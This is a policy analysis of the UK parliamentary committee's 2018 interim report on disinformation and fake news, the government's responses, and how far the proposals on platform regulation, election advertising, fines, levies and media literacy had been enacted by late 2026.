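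The committee also wanted an outside body to audit the companies' algorithms and security, much as accountants audit their finances. It worried that engineers' biases about race or gender could enter an algorithm and spread. Claire Wardle of First Draft suggested asking why a company had created an algorithm and what it used to measure success. An auditor could usefully ask these questions without ordering anyone to delete a post. But financial auditors have accounting standards to check against, and the committee proposed no equivalent for a news feed.

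In paragraph 15, the report recommended basing online standards on the rules that Ofcom enforces for television and radio, including those on accuracy and impartiality. Ofcom's chief executive, Sharon White, had called for greater regulation of social media that July and promised an outline in the autumn.

### The free-expression objection and the German example

Hancock gave the committee the best argument against this approach when he warned of "tricky territory" once a regulator was "policing the publication of politicians". He was talking about a German law on hate speech, but his warning applies even more strongly to the broadcasting rules. A broadcaster can be impartial by giving several parties a hearing during a programme, but a candidate's post is partisan by design, so a rule that made each post impartial would prohibit campaigning. An accuracy rule would require officials to decide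 disputed claims during an election. The committee may have meant the rules to cover only how companies select and rank posts, which would be less intrusive, but it did not say so.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, objected to giving the decision to companies, telling the committee that users would not want a private company to be "the arbiter of truth". Facebook had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but paragraph 60 would have created the incentive she was worried about. A company could be sued for leaving a post up but would lose very little by taking down a lawful one. The committee proposed no penalty for wrongful removal that might have balanced this.

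The committee's answer to both was Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. The German government had first asked companies to remove hate speech voluntarily, and passed the law when that failed. The committee described the Act, slightly inaccurately, as requiring removal within 24 hours, with fines of €20 million. The 24-hour limit applied to reported posts that were manifestly unlawful, while other unlawful posts generally had a limit of seven days. The maximum fine for a company was €50 million.

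The committee acknowledged that some people considered the law a blunt instrument that could interfere with free speech. It replied that one in six of Facebook's moderators now worked in Germany, and called this "practical evidence that legislation can work".

The figure suggests that the law made Facebook spend money. It doesn't show whether the moderators removed the right posts, which was what Bickert and Hancock were asking. The evidence was also very early, since Lewandowsky had supplied it before Facebook's hearing on 8 February 2018 and companies had faced the law's full requirements only since 1 January. NetzDG is also a poor model for regulating disinformation, because it dealt with speech that was already a crime in Germany. It would not normally have covered a false claim about the cost of EU membership.

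In October ministers did not announce a decision on harmful content. A government spokesman told PoliticsHome that the White Paper would contain proposals for making the internet safer. The committee had asked for the White Paper to include the new legal category, so the timetable on this subject was roughly the one it had requested, although the White Paper had been delayed from autumn to winter.

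### Rules for online campaigning

The proposals on elections were more precise. The simplest was the digital imprint, a label on online campaign material identifying who published it and on whose behalf. Printed leaflets already had to carry one, and the Electoral Commission had been asking for an online version since 2003. The committee also suggested a permanent banner on paid political adverts, because an advert can lose the notice that someone paid for it as people share it.

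Because an imprint helps only the people who see the advert, the committee also wanted a public register of all political advertising. Companies would also have to publish searchable information on who had paid for each advert, which country it came from and how the advertiser had targeted it. This would have let rivals and journalists compare what a campaign told different groups. The Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, an industry body, wanted one central register instead of separate ones run by the companies.

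Deciding which adverts belong in the register is difficult. The committee wanted to include adverts that used political language but were not backed by a party. Facebook objected that there is no universal definition of a political issue advert. An advert about fuel prices, for example, might come from a pressure group or a garage. A register that covered only parties and registered campaigners at first would have avoided most of this difficulty, and would have included Vote Leave and BeLeave.

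The committee was less sure what to do about lookalike audiences. In paragraph 50 it asked regulators to consider whether users should be able to opt out of them. In paragraph 141 it thought limiting their use might be better than the outright ban on micro-targeting that the advertising institute wanted. In paragraph 142 it recommended banning political adverts aimed at lookalike audiences. Such a ban would make opting out of those adverts unnecessary, so the three passages read as if the committee had not settled its position.

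The committee also proposed a minimum number of people for any targeted political message, but left the number for others to agree. The idea, which also came from the advertising institute, was to push politicians towards saying the same thing to everyone. Its effect would depend on the number chosen. With a minimum of 10,000, a campaign could still send seven different messages in a constituency of 70,000 voters. A minimum would also do little to prevent targeting by a single characteristic, which Tappin and colleagues found no less effective than using several, because even a group like women over 50 is large enough to pass almost any minimum.

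The Electoral Commission's chief executive, Claire Bassett, told the committee that some campaigners regarded the maximum fine of £20,000 per offence as "the cost of doing business". The committee recommended replacing this maximum with a percentage of turnover, like the ICO's, but did not specify the percentage. At the ICO's 4%, a campaign that spent the full £7 million allowed to Vote Leave could have been fined £280,000.

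A maximum fine based only on a percentage of turnover would be too low for small campaigns, however. Four per cent of the £675,315 that Vote Leave paid for BeLeave's advertising is about £27,000, and for any campaign with a turnover below £500,000 the maximum would be less than the existing £20,000. The ICO's rule avoids this by setting the maximum at £17 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is greater. The committee quoted that rule in paragraph 28 but left the fixed sum out of its own recommendation.

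The committee also asked for a separate category for digital spending, because campaigns could report it under headings as broad as "advertising". It wanted large campaigns to submit their spending returns sooner than the six months they were allowed. It also wanted a longer period of regulation before a vote, and a power for the Electoral Commission to demand information from tech companies.

The government refused to change the rules on political spending online, PoliticsHome reported. The government also did not answer the request for a code on social media advertising during elections, according to Sharecast News' *Government's response to fake news report 'disappointing', says committee* (2018). The Cabinet Office had already been consulting on imprints since the summer.

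### Three accepted, four rejected, nine unanswered

Wiggin's *DCMS Select Committee Chair Damian Collins MP says Government response* reports the committee's own published count, in which the government had accepted three of 42 recommendations outright, rejected four and not responded to nine. The total of 42 is reasonable, since about ten of the 53 entries in the committee's list are findings that don't recommend any action.

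Ministers answered the remaining 26 recommendations without clearly accepting or refusing them. They usually described work already under way. In paragraph 18, for example, the committee had asked the government to support research into how disinformation spreads, and to set up a group of experts to devise a visible rating of how well websites check their facts. The response, as Johnstone quotes it, listed research projects on the scale and impact of disinformation, including some at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. This partly met the request for research but did not provide the rating. On the ICO, ministers offered more money and staff without the levy. Both answers could generously be counted as partial acceptances.

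The best-known recommendation that ministers accepted was to drop the phrase "fake news", and they said they had already been moving away from it for several months. The count therefore fairly shows how little the committee had changed the government's plans, but it is less useful as a measure of how far the two sides agreed. The barrister Zoe McCallum took a kinder view of the response, writing in *DCMS final report disinformation and fake news some initial thoughts* (2019) that the government had already accepted "a number of" the interim recommendations.

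The government's failure to respond to some proposals also has an innocent explanation. The committee complained that ministers had ignored its proposed audit of the online advertising market for fake accounts, and its call for the National Crime Agency to investigate "malign actors". It had addressed the audit request to the Competition and Markets Authority, and its request for an election advertising code to the Electoral Commission. Both bodies are independent of ministers, and ministers do not direct the National Crime Agency's investigations. The government could still have said whether it supported the proposals.

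Collins called the response "disappointing and a missed opportunity", and accused ministers of using other investigations to delay "desperately needed announcements". The government's spokesman told PoliticsHome that it had considered the report carefully, that its response outlined work across government, and that it looked forward to the committee's final report.

The government was sensible to wait on some subjects. The ICO did not publish its findings on political data until November, and the committee itself had looked to the White Paper for an answer in ten of its 53 entries. It had also promised "more substantive recommendations" in a further report. But Collins was right to complain of delay on the maximum fine for campaigns, which did not depend on any of this. The Electoral Commission had finished its case against Vote Leave in July, and its chief executive had already told MPs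 that £20,000 was too low.

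## What became of the proposals, 2019 to 2026

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its final report on 18 February 2019. It repeated many of its earlier requests and complained that ministers had not properly answered several of them. It again asked for a new legal category for social media companies, levies to fund the ICO and education, a public register of political adverts, and a turnover-based maximum fine for campaigns. Parliament has since passed two Acts that cover some of this, and a third bill was before the House of Lords at the end of November 2026.

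### The final report and the government's reply

The committee's main addition was a detailed plan for an independent regulator to enforce a compulsory Code of Ethics, similar to Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. The code would define harmful content. "Technical experts" would write it, which was an odd choice because deciding which lawful posts are harmful has little to do with engineering. The regulator could demand information, inspect companies' algorithms and security, take up complaints from the public and start legal proceedings that could lead to large fines.

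The committee dropped the ban on political adverts aimed at lookalike audiences and the minimum audience size from its final list of recommendations. It asked the government instead to "explore ways of regulating" tools such as custom audiences, and to extend privacy law to the guesses companies make about people from their data. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, may have influenced this change. When the committee asked her in November 2018 whether lookalike audiences were legal, she said the ICO would have to look at the question in detail, and called for transparency.

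The government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019 and replied to the committee in May. It accepted the need for an independent regulator, legal responsibility for harmful content and substantial fines. It also agreed that the online advertising market needed an audit, and wrote to the Competition and Markets Authority to encourage an investigation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019). But it did not want the regulator to investigate individual complaints, and it again refused to create the new legal category.

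*Government response to DCMS report on disinformation and fake news* (2019), by the law firm RPC, explains why ministers preferred a statutory duty of care to simply making companies liable for content. They thought liability alone would not improve how companies were run or how they managed risk. Under a duty of care, companies would have to protect their users and would be judged on their systems. This was the better design because a company can satisfy the regulator by running a sound process, even if it misses some harmful material, so it has less incentive to delete lawful posts. Sharon White of Ofcom had suggested checking companies' "systems and the processes" when she gave evidence in October 2018. The committee quoted her but still asked for the new category.

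There is some evidence that the committee influenced the White Paper. Jeremy Wright, then culture secretary, told the committee in October 2018 that its final report would be "quite helpful, frankly" to ministers in writing it. In July 2019 the UK Government (2019) said that the proposals reflected the "great consideration" it had given to the committee's recommendations, though it might have said this to any committee as a courtesy. Damian Collins went further in the News Media Association's *Collins*, saying the government had recognised that the inquiry supplied much of the White Paper's evidence.

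The duty of care came from outside the MPs' report. In November 2026 Wright told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the law professor Lorna Woods and her collaborator Will Perrin had persuaded him to adopt it, according to the transcript in *The Online Safety Act* (2026). The MPs probably strengthened the case for regulation but did little to shape the regulation itself.

### The Online Safety Act 2023

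The Act made Ofcom the regulator of search engines and of services where users share content. Companies must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must also take steps to protect them from some content that is legal. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

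Two of the Act's duties resemble those proposed in paragraph 60 of the interim report, on reported content and on content that is easy to find. Under the Act, a company must remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it, and must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, such as terrorist and child abuse material.

How much searching this requires is disputed. Collins told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom had wrongly denied that platforms must look for illegal content proactively. He contrasted the British Act with Canada's new online safety legislation, which expressly exempts companies from scanning for it. The British wording favours Collins, since a company that waits for complaints about a post can hardly prevent people from seeing it. But the word "proportionate" gives Ofcom considerable room to decide how far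 a company must go. Wright, who said he felt a "parental responsibility" for the Act, also thought it allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take.

The Act also gives Ofcom powers similar to the outside audit of algorithms that the committee proposed. Ofcom can demand information about how a company's algorithms work and audit its compliance, but only for the purposes of online safety. The committee wanted people harmed by a post to be able to sue the company, but the Act does not let them sue for a breach of its safety duties. They can complain to the company instead. Users who think a company has wrongly removed their posts can also complain to it, a protection the interim report did not include.

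Disinformation was a much larger part of the plan at first. In the 2019 White Paper, the UK Government expected companies to minimise the spread of misleading and harmful disinformation. The draft bill was narrower by October 2021. It would require the largest platforms to state what they allowed and enforce those rules consistently, but the government agreed that they should not be "arbiters of truth", the phrase Facebook's Monika Bickert had used in 2018. In March 2022 a minister still assured peers that the bill covered disinformation, including some content that was legal but harmful to adults (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)* (2022)).

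The government removed the powers over legal content for adults in late 2022. It kept a plan for an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which Ofcom later set up. In its first statutory report, published in October 2026, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) described Ofcom's role as "narrow". It wrote that asking what Ofcom was doing about online misinformation was much like asking what Ofcom was doing about people making mistakes on the internet. The committee accepted that disinformation was a real threat but thought that overreacting might be a greater one.

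The Act covers some false content. It created an offence of sending a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. It also requires companies to deal with material that amounts to the separate crime of foreign interference. A British campaign that posted invented immigration figures to win votes would not normally commit either offence, but a foreign state's agents who posted the same figures might. The Act leaves out most of what worried the committee in 2018, especially the accurate but inflammatory adverts.

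The committee's wording has lasted better than its regulatory plan. The Online Information Advisory Committee still uses almost exactly the October 2018 definition of disinformation.

### A tax and a fee

The Chancellor announced a Digital Services Tax in the 2018 Budget, and the committee took this as a sign that the government was open to a levy. The tax took effect in April 2020 at 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to groups that make more than £500 million a year worldwide from these activities, with more than £25 million of that from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt. The money goes into general government funds.

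The Online Safety Act introduced a separate fee to pay for Ofcom's work under the Act. It applies to companies with at least £250 million of worldwide revenue from regulated services, unless they earn less than £10 million in the UK. In 2024 Ofcom expected to charge between 0.02% and 0.03% of that worldwide revenue. For example, a social media company with revenue of £1 billion, including £100 million from British users, would owe £1.5 million in Digital Services Tax and up to £300,000 in fees.

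Neither charge is one of the levies the committee proposed in July 2018. The tax is not reserved for any purpose, and the fees go to Ofcom, so neither gives the ICO or digital literacy lessons a guaranteed income. The fees closely match another levy, which the committee proposed in February 2019 to fund its new regulator. But Ofcom already charged broadcasters and telephone companies in a similar way, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the committee influenced the fees. The fees support Ofcom's online safety work, which has brought 450 more people into the organisation, according to its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

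In October 2025, ministers refused the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's request for a media literacy levy. Wiggin reported that they said they understood the reasoning but that a levy could limit innovation. They preferred the existing mixture of public, charitable and voluntary company funding.

That mixture did not look very generous when peers debated it in March 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026), Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, said that at most three of the more than 80 projects supported by the government's digital inclusion fund covered media literacy. Lord Storey, another member, pointed out that platforms already paid for Ofcom's work under the Online Safety Act and said ministers could extend this arrangement to media literacy. This is a good argument because Ofcom already has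 to identify the companies, measure their revenue and collect the money.

### Election law

The digital imprint was the committee's clearest success. In May 2019 the government planned to introduce one that year, according to Wiggin's *DCMS Select Committee publishes Government’s Response to its final report on Disinformation*. But Parliament did not legislate until the Elections Act 2022, and the rules took effect in November 2023, twenty years after the Electoral Commission first asked for them.

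Under the Elections Act 2022, paid political adverts online must carry an imprint, which gives the name and address of the person responsible for publishing the advert and of anyone they were acting for. This applies to any advertiser, all year round. Unpaid posts need an imprint only if they come from certain people or groups, such as parties, candidates and registered campaigners, and are about an election or referendum. If there is no room for the details, a link to them can be enough. The imprint shows who sent an advert, but not why voters received it or what other voters saw.

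No law requires a public register of political adverts. Facebook opened a searchable library of British political adverts in late 2018, but it decides what the library shows. In its final report, the committee called for a register run independently of political parties and the advertising industry. The committee had reason to distrust a voluntary system, since Facebook had recently blocked the work of Who Targets Me?, a group that helped people see how advertisers were targeting them.

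In July 2025 the government promised to raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. The committee had proposed a maximum based on a percentage of turnover, but the fixed sum would be tougher for most campaigns. At the ICO's rate of 4%, the percentage-based maximum would exceed £500,000 only for campaigns with a turnover above £12.5 million, far more than Vote Leave was allowed to spend. A fixed maximum also avoids the committee's mistake of lowering the limit for small campaigns. Even a modest fine can be hard to collect. Barber (2026), in *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over imprint rule breaches*, reported that Reform UK had received a larger fine after missing the deadline for the original one.

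The current elections legislation is the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16. It passed its third reading in the Commons on 2 September 2026 by 411 votes to 102, according to Kieran's *Is anybody gonna find out?* (2026). Angela Rayner told MPs that it delivered much of the Rycroft Review, an independent review of foreign financial interference in British politics. Danny Kruger of Reform UK called it a partisan attempt to "kneecap" his party. A clause that MPs considered that day would stop parties from keeping any donation in cryptocurrency, by treating it as coming from a donor the law does not permit (Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026)).

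The Representation of the People Bill was still before the Lords in late November, when *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported that the Electoral Commission wanted Parliament to strengthen it. One proposed amendment would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services, going much further than the committee did. Peers had not yet considered the amendment, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*.

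### Media literacy in schools

In October 2018 ministers rejected the committee's request to make digital literacy a "fourth pillar" of education, saying that schools already taught it across the national curriculum. The Lords committee heard in 2025 that this teaching could amount to a single lesson or an annual assembly.

A curriculum review in November 2025 made media literacy a priority, and ministers agreed to make citizenship, including media literacy, compulsory in English primary schools. They expect to publish revised programmes of study by spring 2027, for teaching from September 2028. On 16 March 2026 they also published a media literacy action plan, and Lord Leong, speaking for the government that day, called media literacy "a foundational skill" (Parallel Parliament's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2026)).

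This falls some way short of a fourth pillar. The Lords committee had wanted a core subject such as English to take the lead, and Storey warned that reform without teacher training was "building on sand". The new lessons will begin ten years after the interim report appeared.

### Foreign interference

In 2018 the committee made fairly modest proposals on foreign interference. It wanted governments to share information about Russian activity, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, and asked ministers to say how many investigations were under way. In February 2019 it also called for an independent investigation into the Scottish referendum of 2014, the EU referendum and the 2017 general election. The government's reply that May set out no specific action on foreign influence, and in 2020 ministers refused the Intelligence and Security Committee's request for an assessment of the EU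 referendum.

The next major proposal came in March 2026, when the Foreign Affairs Committee, another group of MPs, recommended a national centre to counter disinformation from abroad, like those in France and Sweden. Ministers only partly agreed at first, saying they would consider the idea alongside the Rycroft Review. That review concluded that Britain was already experiencing "information warfare" and that its defences were "worryingly weak".

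In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to detect hostile states' campaigns, identify who was behind them and disrupt them. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), said the committee had recommended "exactly this". Richard Foord, one of its members, wanted the centre to have a basis in law and to answer to Parliament. The proposal should be credited to the committee, since the 2018 report had not asked for such a body. The centre's announced purpose does not include investigating past votes.

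### Status in December 2026

| Proposal in the interim report | Status | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| New legal category for social media companies | Not enacted | The government chose a duty of care instead |
| Duty to act on harmful and illegal content | Partly enacted | Covers illegal content and protects children, but omits most legal disinformation |
| Outside audit of algorithms and security | Partly enacted | Ofcom can inspect and audit for online safety purposes |
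| Levy on tech companies for the ICO | Not enacted | Online safety fees go to Ofcom |
| Levy on social media companies for education | Not enacted | The government refused a similar levy in October 2025 |
| Digital imprint | Enacted | Elections Act 2022, in force since November 2023 |
| Public register of political adverts | Not enacted | Companies' own advert libraries are voluntary |
| Maximum campaign fine based on turnover | Not enacted | The government has promised a fixed maximum of £500,000 |
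| Digital literacy as a fourth pillar of education | Not enacted | New media literacy teaching is due from September 2028 |
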